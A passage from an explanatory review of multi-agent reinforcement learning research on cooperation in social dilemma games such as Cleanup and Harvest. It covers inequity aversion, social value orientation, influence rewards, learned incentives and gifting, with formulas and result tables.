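|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruism and fairness** | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| **Inequity aversion** | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| **Group reward** | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| **Own reward only** | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

In the ordinary version of Cleanup, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the combined preference and in three with inequity aversion. Inequity aversion did little to increase cleaning. It made rewards more equal mainly because the free rider left some apples for its partner.

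Wei and colleagues then varied the two settings separately. In Cleanup, making the agents less selfish increased the total amount of cleaning, but extreme altruism made the work and rewards very unequal. A stronger preference for fairness spread the cleaning and rewards more evenly but hardly changed the total amount of cleaning. In Harvest, greater altruism prevented overharvesting, while fairness had little effect except at an extreme setting. In these tests, concern for the partner's reward produced most of the cooperation, and fairness mainly affected how the agents shared the work and rewards. Guilt may have worked in the larger Cleanup groups for the same reason, since an agent that is ahead benefits when the others earn more.

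The poor result for inequity aversion doesn't contradict Hughes and colleagues' findings, because the experiments differed in important ways. With only two players, even selfish pairs kept the river clean enough for apples to grow, because one agent always cleaned while the other free-rode. The Harvest comparison used a single random seed, so chance could explain some of the differences. Agents with the combined preference tended not to punish free riders. Both agents in each pair had the same preferences, so inequity-averse agents never faced a selfish partner that might exploit them.

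## Do fairness preferences still work when agents differ or cannot see one another's rewards?

In nearly all experiments on inequity aversion, the agents had equal opportunities and knew one another's rewards. Real fishing boats, by contrast, differ in size and equipment, and no crew knows exactly what a catch is worth to another crew. Agents can also differ in how much they care about others, and researchers have studied this difference using a preference called social value orientation.

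### Social value orientation

In psychology, a person's social value orientation is the way they prefer to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave learning agents such a preference. Each agent compares its own recent reward, r, with the average recent reward of the other agents, r̄, and turns the comparison into an angle:

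θ = arctan(r̄ / r)

The angle is 0° if only the agent itself earns anything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others earn anything. The designer gives each agent a target angle, θ*, and the agent learns from

u = (reward from the game) − w|θ* − θ|

where w sets the strength of the preference. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, and one with a target of 90° is an altruist. With w = 0.2 and angles in radians, an altruist that earns as much as the others loses 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.16 at every step.

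The angle depends only on how the group divides its rewards. An agent with a target of 45° has no penalty whether everyone has one apple or a hundred. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler formula, r cos θ* + r̄ sin θ*. At 45° it gives equal weight to the agent's own reward and the others' average, so more apples are always better.

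### Groups with mixed orientations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. In some populations, all agents had the same target angle, while in others the targets varied around a mean with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°.

| Target angles | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
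|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 0°** | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| **All 45°** | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| **All 90°** | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| **Mixed, mean 45°** | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| **Mixed, mean 60°** | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| **Mixed, mean 75°** | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned a high total reward but divided it very unevenly. An altruist needs someone else to earn the rewards, and in a population of altruists nobody prefers that role. Most agents therefore did the cooperative work while a few, against their own preference, specialised in eating.

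Total return doesn't show how rewards are split among agents, so McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's return. It averaged 27.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 in Cleanup for mixed populations, compared with 15.8 and 4.2 for uniform ones. They conclude that diversity leads agents to learn more general policies.

The evidence that diversity itself helps is weaker. The best mixed populations had a mean of 75°, and there was no uniform population at 75° for comparison. At 45°, the only mean that both kinds of population shared, mixing made little difference in either game. When the mean was high, more variation helped slightly in HarvestPatch (p = 0.03) but had no significant effect in Cleanup (p = 0.30). Strong but not total concern for others may have mattered more than the mixture.

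The orientations clearly affected behaviour, though. In one successful mixed population per game, agents with higher targets were more likely to spare the last apple of a patch and kept further away from one another. They also cleaned more and left for the river while apples were still in sight.

Madhushani and colleagues found that mixed orientations also produce varied behaviour in two-player games modelled on the Stag Hunt and Chicken. A selfish agent trained against these partners learned to adjust to each one, but in a game modelled on the Prisoner's Dilemma it settled on one fixed policy.

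### When equal rewards are the wrong target

Inequity aversion treats a gap in rewards as a sign of selfish behavior, which makes sense only if equally cooperative agents earn equal rewards. Hughes and colleagues had warned that their method would need care in games with unequal outcomes, and *Fairness over Equality* shows what can go wrong.

Its simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs are years in prison. One prisoner is a repeat offender, which adds five years to every sentence. The last two columns rescale each prisoner's outcomes so that the worst counts as 0 and the best as 1.

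| First offender | Repeat offender | First offender's years | Repeat offender's years | First offender, rescaled | Repeat offender, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 1 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 2 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The repeat offender always serves more raw years than the first offender. Even if it exploits a cooperating first offender, it serves five years and the first offender serves three, so an inequity-averse first offender would incur a guilt penalty for being ahead.

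Envy also gives the repeat offender more reason to defect. Suppose the first offender cooperates and the repeat offender has an envy weight of α. Cooperating is worth −6 − 5α to the repeat offender, and defecting is worth −5 − 2α. Defecting is better by 1 + 3α, compared with 1 without envy. Guilt can't correct this because the repeat offender never receives a higher reward than the first offender.

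Comparing the rescaled outcomes removes the problem. When both agents cooperate, both score 0.67 and neither incurs a penalty. When the repeat offender exploits its partner, it is ahead by 1 and incurs a guilt penalty of β. Cooperating is then worth −6 to the offender and defecting −5 − β, so cooperating is better when β is above 1.

### Low earners in Harvest

*Fairness over Equality* then introduced unequal versions of Harvest and Coins. In one version of Harvest, five of the ten agents earned 1.5 per apple and the other five earned 0.5. As in the original Harvest, agents could remove one another from play with a beam. The agents used deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and saw only the area around them.

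With inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind, received large penalties and eventually stopped moving, while the high earners collected the remaining apples. With a social value orientation of 45°, both types fired the beam equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of play. The researchers infer that the low earners were targeting the high earners, since removing a high earner narrows the gap in rewards. Both preferences had improved on selfish learning in Harvest when all ten agents were alike, so the unequal rewards probably caused these failures.

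The repair has three parts:

- **Reward ranges.** Each agent's recent reward, e, becomes (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min), where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest values it has reached so far. As the conference version of *Fairness over Equality* makes clear, only the social penalties use this scaled value. The agent's reward from the game stays the same.
- **Individual weights.** Agents with more effect on the others get a stronger social preference. In Harvest, the researchers multiplied the inequity penalties by 6 for high earners and by 4 for low earners.
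- **Local sharing.** An agent learns the scaled rewards of the agents it can see. For an agent out of sight, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent in view.

With these changes, both types of agent in Harvest harvested actively and were out of play equally often. In Coins with one high earner and one low earner, selfish agents took coins of either colour and averaged about zero reward. Ordinary inequity aversion helped somewhat, while the modified version led both agents to collect only coins of their own colour.

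The repair also helped when agents earned the same rewards but had different abilities. In another version of Harvest, where half the agents had a wider beam, ordinary inequity aversion raised returns but widened the gap between the two types of agent. The repaired version closed the gap.

These experiments compare the original methods with all three changes at once, so they don't show how much each change contributes. The designers also chose the individual weights, and they knew which agents had the advantage. The reward range reflects only what an agent has earned, not what it could earn. If others have always kept an agent away from the apples, its range will be narrow, and a few apples will give it a high score.

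Even with local sharing, agents still have to tell one another how well they are doing, and a selfish agent could gain by lying.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026), each agent can see during training what the others observe and do, but not what rewards they receive. It learns a model of its own reward and applies this model to the others' experiences to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

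The model, f(o, a, o′), predicts the agent's reward when it observes o, takes action a and then observes o′. If another agent j goes from observation o_j to o_j′ by taking action a_j, the estimate of its reward is

r̂_j = f(o_j, a_j, o_j′)

In Escape Room, for instance, a self-referenced agent that has left through the open door has learned that this is worth 10. When it sees another agent at the open door, it assumes that agent gets 10 too. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation also judges a partner by the agent's own values, but it evaluates them from the agent's own position rather than the partner's.

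An agent that only cleans could forget how much reward an apple gives, so each agent also keeps training on its own past rewards. The estimated rewards then replace the true ones in one of three preferences: inequity aversion, the simpler form of social value orientation, or plain benevolence, which adds a share of the others' average recent reward to the agent's own.

An agent can use the estimates in two ways. In the *reward version*, it adds the social term to its reward and learns as usual, as the inequity-averse agents of 2018 did.

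The *policy-update version* leaves the reward alone. Its learning algorithm, PPO, includes a critic, V, that predicts the agent's future return from what it observes. An action becomes more likely if things turn out better than the critic predicted. The policy-update version also checks whether things turned out better than predicted for each of the others:

δ_j = r̂_j + γV(o_j′) − V(o_j)

A benevolent agent adds the average of these scores, combined over later steps, to its own. If it strips an apple patch and the others' positions become less valuable, that action earns less credit.

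The reward version can also include a *look-ahead*. An agent that has just cleaned the river has earned nothing, so it appears far behind, although it may soon have apples to eat. The look-ahead therefore takes the other agent's recent reward and adds the critic's scaled value for that agent's position, V(o_j′).

### Who gets the apples in Cleanup?

The main experiments used five agents in Escape Room, five in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. Each agent learned independently with PPO and saw the whole map. The researchers tuned the settings on three random seeds, then trained each chosen setting from scratch on eight new seeds. They compared self-referenced agents with selfish agents and with agents that received the others' true rewards.

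Besides collective return, they measured Nash welfare, which is high only if the group earns a lot and shares it fairly evenly. For N agents with average returns R₁, …, R_N, it is

NW = exp((1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + Rᵢ)) − 1

with negative returns counted as zero. (In Escape Room, where pulling the lever costs 1, the researchers first added 5 to every return.) If five agents earn 300 each, their Nash welfare is 300. If three earn 500 and two earn nothing, the total is the same, but Nash welfare falls to 41.

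The table gives results for Cleanup, using the settings chosen for high collective return.

| Preference | Source of others' rewards | Apples | Poorest agent's return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (selfish)** | – | 248 | 5 | 37 |
| **Benevolence** | True rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| **Benevolence** | Estimates, reward version | 1,512 | 0 | 85 |
| **Benevolence** | Estimates, policy-update version | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
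| **Inequity aversion** | True rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| **Inequity aversion** | Estimates, reward version with look-ahead | 1,353 | 251 | 270 |

The most productive group split into eaters and cleaners. Its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The self-referenced inequity-averse group gathered about 12% fewer apples but divided them almost equally. Its two poorest agents did 51% of the cleaning, not far above the 40% they would do if all agents cleaned equally.

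Estimating rewards doesn't by itself make a group fairer. Benevolent agents that used the estimates in their reward divided the apples about as unequally as those that used the true rewards. The policy-update version helped benevolent agents but not inequity-averse ones, which gathered only 590 apples. Agents in that version have no reason to avoid being ahead, because it never lowers their return.

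It is also unclear whether the estimates work better than true rewards for inequity-averse agents. The group with true rewards had no look-ahead, and the look-ahead roughly doubled the self-referenced group's harvest. The researchers suggest that without it, guilty agents compare themselves with a cleaner that has nothing yet and stop eating. But with seven agents, a self-referenced group without the look-ahead gathered 1,069 apples, while the group with true rewards gathered 345. Those two groups had different penalty weights, and the researchers say they have not isolated the cause.

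In Escape Room, self-referenced agents reached the best possible total of 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever every time and lost 1 each. The researchers then had each agent track everyone's estimated returns across episodes and discount its own gains if it had been ahead. In one such group, every agent got to leave regularly and the poorest gained 1.27 per episode. The total fell to 13, because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever first about 35% of the time, and if five agents choose independently at that rate, exactly three pull it only 18% of the time.

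### A retest of inequity aversion in Harvest

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, the inequity-averse agents with true rewards use the same reward formula as the 2018 agents of Hughes and colleagues. Like those earlier agents, they did much better than selfish agents in Cleanup. But they failed badly in Harvest, where envy had brought a large improvement in 2018.

| Preference in Harvest | Source of others' rewards | Collective return | Poorest agent's return | Nash welfare |
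|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (selfish)** | – | 211 | 28 | 30 |
| **Inequity aversion** | True rewards | −1,935 | −771 | 0.2 |
| **Inequity aversion** | Estimates, reward version with look-ahead | 271 | 0.3 | 15 |
| **Benevolence** | True rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 6 |
| **Benevolence** | Estimates, policy-update version | 416 | 8.5 | 36 |
| **Own reward, rescaled** | – | 302 | 31 | 42 |

The return of −1,935 includes fines. Even a group that ate nothing would need about 38 fines per episode, at 51 points each, to lose that much. Envious agents that see true rewards see every gap at every step, so they constantly have a reason to fine someone. The loss varied widely between seeds, with a 95% interval of ±4,576, but the failure was consistent, because a Nash welfare of 0.2 ± 0.1 means hardly any agent earned more than a few points on any seed.

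This was not an exact replication, as the two studies of Harvest differed in several ways:

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning algorithm** | A3C | PPO |
| **Group size** | 5 | 7 |
| **Envious agents** | As few as one | All |
| **View** | 15 × 15 window | Whole map |
| **Others' recent rewards** | Visible to the agent as it acts | Used only in learning |

Group size and the number of envious agents could plausibly explain the different result, because each additional agent is another that an envious agent can fall behind and another that can issue fines. This failure and the weak results for inequity aversion in Wei and colleagues' two-player Harvest suggest that the 2018 success depends on the setup.

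Benevolent agents also did badly when their reward used estimated rewards instead of true ones, averaging −1,604 in Harvest, again with huge variation. In groups of nine, nearly every method with a social preference, including self-referenced inequity aversion, ended far below zero.

The agents in the last row of the first Harvest table ignored the others completely, and the researchers had changed only the scale of each agent's own rewards. These agents still had the highest Nash welfare in the game, so a high score does not show that agents care about one another.

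### When agents see only part of the map

The researchers also repeated Cleanup and Harvest with agents that saw only a 15 × 15 window around them. The policy-update version still performed well. Its benevolent agents gathered about 1,280 apples in Cleanup, about as many as with a full view, and 1,725 when they also had a memory.

The inequity-averse group that had shared so evenly now gathered nothing, at least without a memory. The reward estimates were not at fault, since their correlation with the true rewards stayed between 0.98 and 0.99. Removing the look-ahead from this group, and adding it to a group with true rewards, showed where the problem lay:

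| Apples in Cleanup, partial view | Without look-ahead | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimated rewards** | 111 | 0 |
| **True rewards** | 573 | 0 |

An agent that sees only a small area can usually tell when another agent nearby is rewarded, because an apple disappears where that agent is standing. The value of a position depends on much more, such as how clean the river is and how many apples are growing elsewhere. With a partial view, the critic has to estimate another agent's prospects while seeing a different part of the map. Its errors can make equal prospects look unequal, and an inequity-averse agent then changes its behaviour to correct the apparent difference. Benevolence in the policy update is more robust because similar errors only add noise to the credit each action receives.

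### When agents value apples differently

Self-referenced estimates match the true rewards only if all agents earn the same reward for the same event. To test what happens when rewards differ, the researchers gave two of the five agents in Cleanup a reward of 2 per apple and the other three a reward of 1, keeping the earlier settings.

The poorest agent still earned more in the self-referenced groups than in the groups with true rewards, with 224 instead of 117 under inequity aversion and 101 instead of 1 under benevolence. But in all the groups, agents who valued apples more ate about as many as the others, and so ended with about twice the return. Even the agents that knew the true values did not adjust for them, so the experiment can't show whether judging others by one's own values would mislead an agent that would otherwise adjust.

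Self-reference has an effect similar to the reward-range repair. An agent that values every apple at 1 sees no gap between itself and a neighbour that has eaten as many, even if the neighbour earns 2 per apple. If the low earners in the unequal version of Harvest had judged the high earners this way, they might have had less reason to zap them, although neither paper tests this.

The same inability to see the difference would be harmful if the difference reflected need. An agent that needs many apples to get by, and so gets little value from each, would look as well off as its neighbours. And if agents earn rewards from entirely different events, an agent can't learn from its own experience what those events are worth to the others.

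## Does rewarding agents for influencing one another produce cooperation?

An inequity-averse agent needs some measure of how well the others are doing, while an agent that tries to influence others only needs to see how they act. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an intrinsic reward for changing what others do. They expected this to make agents coordinate, because two agents can't coordinate unless at least one responds to the other.

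### How the influence reward works

After each step, agent k works out how much its action affected agent j:

1. It takes the probabilities of j's possible actions, given what k really did.
2. It works out what those probabilities would have been for each action k might have chosen.
3. It averages the results of step 2, giving more weight to the actions k was more likely to choose. This average describes how j would act if it took no notice of k.
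4. It receives a reward for the difference between the probabilities in step 1 and the average in step 3.

The reward adds up these differences over all the other agents:

c_k = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | a_k, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

Here sⱼ is what j observes, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities P and Q, it equals Σ P ln(P/Q), which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The agent learns from αe + βc, where e is its reward from the game and α and β are weights.

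Suppose k moves or stays with equal probability. If k moves, j heads for the apples with probability 0.9, and if k stays, with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5. When k moves, it earns

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

It earns the same for staying. If j ignored k, the reward would be zero.

The average of this reward over k's actions is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much one action reveals about the other. If k moves only one time in five, each move earns 0.92 because j's response differs greatly from its average behaviour, while staying earns 0.08. The mutual information falls from 0.37 to 0.25. An agent that always did the same thing would earn nothing. The reward therefore favours agents that vary their actions in ways that others respond to.

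### Three versions

In the basic version, the researchers read agent j's probabilities directly from its policy network during training. Some agents, the influencers, acted first, and the others saw those actions before choosing their own. Influencers could not influence one another.

In the second version, every agent sent a message at each step, and all the others saw it at the next step. Each message was one symbol from a small set, and the symbols had no meaning at the start. A separate part of each agent's network chose the messages and received the influence reward, while the part that chose the agent's actions learned only from the game reward. In Cleanup, the messages worked best when the part that chose them received no game reward.

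In the third version, each agent learned a model that predicted the others' next actions from their previous actions and its own view. The agent used this model to estimate its influence, so it could train without access to the others' policies. The model's predictions were less reliable for agents out of view, so each agent earned the reward only for influencing agents it could see.

### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

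Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five with A3C and compared their collective rewards with the scores that Hughes and colleagues had reported for inequity-averse agents:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish A3C** | 89 | 485 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 275 | 750 |
| **Influence, basic version** | 190 | 1,073 |
| **Influence through messages** | 166 | 951 |
| **Influence, learned model** | 392 | 588 |

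All three versions did better than selfish agents in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The learned-model version is the most realistic because its agents train independently, but in Harvest it scored only about a fifth more than selfish agents.

Agents with the same inputs and a similar network but no influence reward generally did worse, so the gains did not come merely from the extra information or the larger networks. Jaques and colleagues also excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because a missing competitor makes the rest of the group look cooperative. The influence agents still scored higher than selfish ones on collective reward multiplied by equality.

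Each score comes from the best settings in a random search, with five seeds. The best weight on influence ranged from 0.15 to 4.8 across the versions and games, so a designer can't expect one value to work everywhere.

### An agent whose movements became a signal

In one successful Cleanup group, a single agent had the influence reward. It moved only when it was going after an apple, while the others wandered around as they waited for apples to grow.

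The influencer's movements therefore showed the others whether there were apples. At one point it headed for an apple that a neighbour couldn't see, and the neighbour became more likely to go that way too. At another, an agent that had been cleaning the river could tell from the influencer's behaviour that no apples had appeared yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance, which bees use to tell one another where to find food.

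The signal gave the others useful information, and it could make cleaning more worthwhile if cleaners learned sooner that their work had succeeded. But agents still had an incentive to let others clean. Jaques and colleagues found the example by looking through their high-scoring groups, so it shows one way influence can help but doesn't show how often this happens.

They also built a small test in which one agent was trapped in a box. The other could open the box or eat apples, which never ran out. A selfish agent never opened it, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps. An agent gave up almost no reward by opening the box, so this was not a social dilemma. Under the same formula, an agent could also earn a reward by shutting a free neighbour in, although a trapped neighbour would have fewer actions left to influence.

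### Influence can also do harm

The formula measures the size of a change in behaviour but not its direction. In the numerical example, if k's move drove j away from the apples, so that j approached them with probability 0.1 if k moved and 0.9 if k stayed, the reward for moving would still be 0.37.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may influence one another in uncooperative ways, and that the results may depend on the game and on the balance between the two rewards. They argue that messages avoid the problem because a listener can ignore them and acts only to earn reward from the game, so it should learn to respond only to messages that help it.

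Their evidence fits this argument. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Influence was also rare, rising above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, as it would if listeners responded only when a message was useful. However, settings that help agents learn well could raise both influence and reward, which weakens the correlation as evidence.

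The argument also depends on agents meeting repeatedly. Jaques and colleagues point out that a liar loses influence as its listeners learn to ignore it, which may not happen if agents meet only once. A message can also help the listener while harming the group. In Harvest, an agent that truthfully reveals the last apple in a patch helps its neighbour take that apple and destroy the patch.

Later researchers have mostly tried to distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, as Zhou and colleagues did with their Reciprocators. *PIMAEX* (2025) adds a reward term that multiplies influence by the influenced agent's reward. With an influence of 0.37, an agent would earn 0.37 if its neighbour then gained 1, and lose 0.74 if the neighbour lost 2. This discourages harmful influence, but agents again need to know one another's rewards, which the original method avoided. *PIMAEX* is also mainly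 meant to get agents to explore together.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) instead has each agent try to keep control over its own future. The designer can make an agent selfish or altruistic by choosing whose control it tries to increase, which the influence reward doesn't allow.

Attempts to repeat the original results have been less encouraging. Heemskerk (2020), in *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained several kinds of agent in Cleanup and Harvest with PPO and found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards made a significant difference. PPO failed altogether in Harvest. However, Heemskerk did not tune the settings, and the wide range of weights in the original study suggests that tuning matters a great deal.

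Jaques helped write the public code for the two games. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, the code's published results come from untuned PPO, and A3C, the algorithm in the original study, remains untested. The evidence for the influence reward therefore still comes largely from the 2018 experiments.

### Learning to pay others

An agent can influence others more directly by giving them rewards. In Escape Room, for instance, an agent that wants to leave could reward another for pulling the lever. In Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), an agent learns whom to reward and for what.

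Giving ordinary agents an extra action for rewarding others may not be enough to produce cooperation. A reward has little effect until the recipient has learned from it, which may take many episodes. An ordinary agent is trained to maximize its return within the current episode, so it may learn not to give rewards.

A LIO agent therefore has two separate parts. Its policy chooses actions as usual. Its *incentive function* looks at the current situation and at what the others have just done, then sets a payment for each of them between zero and a fixed maximum. Training repeats the following steps:

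1. The agents play an episode. Each receives its reward from the game plus any payments from the others.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of this combined reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each payer calculates how slightly different payments in step 1 would have changed the others' updates in step 2, and how those changes would have affected its own game reward in step 3.
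5. It adjusts its incentive function to increase that reward, minus a penalty for the payments it made.

The calculation in step 4 uses the chain rule. If ηᵢ stands for the settings of agent i's incentive function, θⱼ for agent j's updated policy and Jᵢ for agent i's return from the game, then

∂Jᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θⱼ/∂ηᵢ)(∂Jᵢ/∂θⱼ)

The first factor is the effect of the rewards i gives j on what j learns, and the second is the effect of j's new policy on i. In the basic version, the agent giving rewards has access to the others' policies and updates. A decentralised version estimates the others' policies from their actions, but it still requires their observations and rewards, and it assumes that they use reinforcement learning.

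Yang and colleagues analyze the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting a cooperator and −3 for being exploited. Defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating. If its partner gives it a reward of p for cooperating and q for defecting, the player learns to cooperate when p − q is greater than 1. The partner gains 2 when the player cooperates, whatever the partner itself does, so it keeps raising p and lowering q. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents end up cooperating. In both the proof and their experiment with this game, giving rewards does not reduce the giver's own payoff.

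### Lever-pullers and paid cleaners

LIO came close to the highest possible total reward in the two-agent Escape Room and in a three-agent version where two agents must pull the lever, for which the maximum is 8. The agents that ended up at the lever had received incentives for pulling it and almost none for other actions. The decentralised version also solved both games, but more slowly. Ordinary learners with an extra action for giving incentives sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely over 20 runs.

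Yang and colleagues tested pairs of agents in Cleanup, on small maps that both agents could see in full. One agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned much more than ordinary learners or agents with the guilt penalty, and came close to what agents trained centrally on their joint reward earned.

The researchers also tested the apple collector's incentive function on scripted partners. Partway through training, it gave larger rewards for hitting the waste with the cleaning beam than for missing it. Later it rewarded misses too, probably because the collector's real partner had stopped missing and the function no longer had examples of misses to learn from.

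Even when agents care about one another, the poorest can end up doing nearly all the cleaning, as happened in the most productive Cleanup group in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. LIO gives cleaners a reason to accept that role by rewarding them.

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* that LIO changes the original dilemma because it doesn't deduct the rewards an agent gives from that agent's own reward. The giver's incentive function does receive a penalty, but in Cleanup its weight was only 0.0001, so giving a reward of 2 added a penalty of 0.0002. Yang and colleagues found this weight hard to set. If it is too high, agents stop giving rewards before anyone has learned from them, and if it is zero, they may give rewards for no purpose.

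Incentives can also support an arrangement in which only one agent cooperates. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected. The pair's combined game reward was about −3 per round, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. The ordinary learner could not reward cooperation in return. Yang and colleagues warn that agents could misuse incentives to exploit others, and note that recipients can't refuse an incentive.

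### Gifts that come out of one's own reward

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the simpler option of adding a "give" action to ordinary learners. Ten agents played the original Harvest, with its removal beam. They could also fire a gifting beam, which divided a reward of 1 among the agents it reached. Lupu and Precup compared three rules:

- **Zero-sum:** the giver loses 1 for each gift.
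- **Fixed budget:** each agent can give away 40 per episode at no cost to itself.
- **Replenishable budget:** an agent earns 1 to give away for every two apples it collects.

Agents with either budget went through the same collapse as those without gifts, from about episode 1,500 to 3,500. Only the zero-sum groups avoided it. Their returns dipped briefly and peaked by about episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

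Generosity was probably not the main reason. The training method made agents act at random some of the time, so they sometimes gave by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, they lost reward each time this happened with another agent in range. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned to remove neighbours partly to avoid these losses. That made them accurate with the removal beam before apples became scarce, so they could then use it to limit the number of harvesters, as the agents in Perolat and colleagues' study eventually did.

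Lupu and Precup also found some sign of restraint when they switched off both beams and tested agents from different stages of training. The zero-sum agents became greedy more slowly and sometimes left isolated apples alone. The researchers believe gifts had encouraged this. But the agents eventually became greedy, and under all three rules they almost stopped giving.

Gifts may work better when agents mainly need to coordinate. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, found that gifts helped selfish agents settle on the better of two stable outcomes in risky coordination games. In these games, an agent already does best by cooperating when the other agent cooperates, so gifts only have to help them reach mutual cooperation.

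### Is this reciprocity?

The influence reward doesn't require an agent to reciprocate. An agent earns the same reward for influencing a neighbour whether that neighbour has helped or harmed it.

LIO is closer to a wage system, in which one agent rewards another for useful behaviour and the recipient works for the reward. This is an exchange of favours in a loose sense, but the rewards depend on what the recipient is doing now, not on how it has treated the agent giving them. A reciprocator would also cooperate with a steady cooperator, whereas the LIO agent in the lopsided pair defected.

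The gift-giving agents in Harvest couldn't reciprocate reliably because they couldn't tell one another apart. Lupu and Precup draw on research into reciprocal altruism in animals, in which one animal gives something up to help another and gets help back later. This kind of altruism requires many chances to help, which Harvest provided, and some way to spot cheaters, which the agents lacked.

Kong and colleagues come closer to reciprocity with an agent called LASE, which gives more to partners that help it more. It compares its expected return after a partner's action with the average over everything the partner might have done, then gives away a share of its reward:

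share = (expected return − average) / [(N − 1) × (best − worst)]

Here N is the number of agents, and "best" and "worst" are the agent's highest and lowest expected returns across the partner's possible actions. A negative result counts as zero, so harmful partners get nothing. The gifts come out of the LASE agent's own reward.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperating LASE agent earns 3 if its partner cooperates and 0 if not. If it estimated a 50% chance of cooperation and the partner cooperates, it gives the partner (3 − 1.5)/3, or half, of its reward. At an estimate of 90% it gives only a tenth, and at 100% it gives nothing. Like the Reciprocator, LASE rewards a partner for treating it better than expected, so a reliable cooperator receives less and less. This may be one reason why LASE agents in Kong and colleagues' analysis of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated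 more than half the time but did not settle on full cooperation.

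## Can purely selfish agents learn reciprocity by anticipating how others learn?

Imitators, Reciprocators and inequity-averse agents cooperate partly because a designer has altered their rewards. A learning-aware agent keeps the game's own reward but may still learn to cooperate, because how it treats a partner affects what that partner learns to do.

### Why ordinary learners end up defecting

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method that started this line of research, usually called LOLA. They compared it with an ordinary selfish learner, or "naive learner". Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the settings of the two agents' policies, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first agent's expected return. A naive learner repeatedly changes its settings in the direction that raises its return most:

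θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁

Here δ is the step size. The formula treats θ₂ as constant, although the partner is changing it at the same time.

Their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as Yang and colleagues', with −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2.

A simplified model shows how naive learners come to defect. Suppose a player cooperates with probability a if its partner has just defected, and with probability a + r if its partner has just cooperated, so that r measures how strongly the player reciprocates. Each extra act of cooperation by the partner lowers the partner's own reward by 1 and brings back 2r on average, so it is worthwhile only if r is above one half. Players with random policies have an average r of zero, so naive learners start by learning to defect. Once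 both always defect, there is no cooperation to reciprocate, so changing r affects neither player's reward.

### The LOLA update

A LOLA agent tries to maximise its return after its partner's next learning step. It assumes that the partner is a naive learner with step size η, so that the step is Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂. If the step is small, the agent's return afterwards is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

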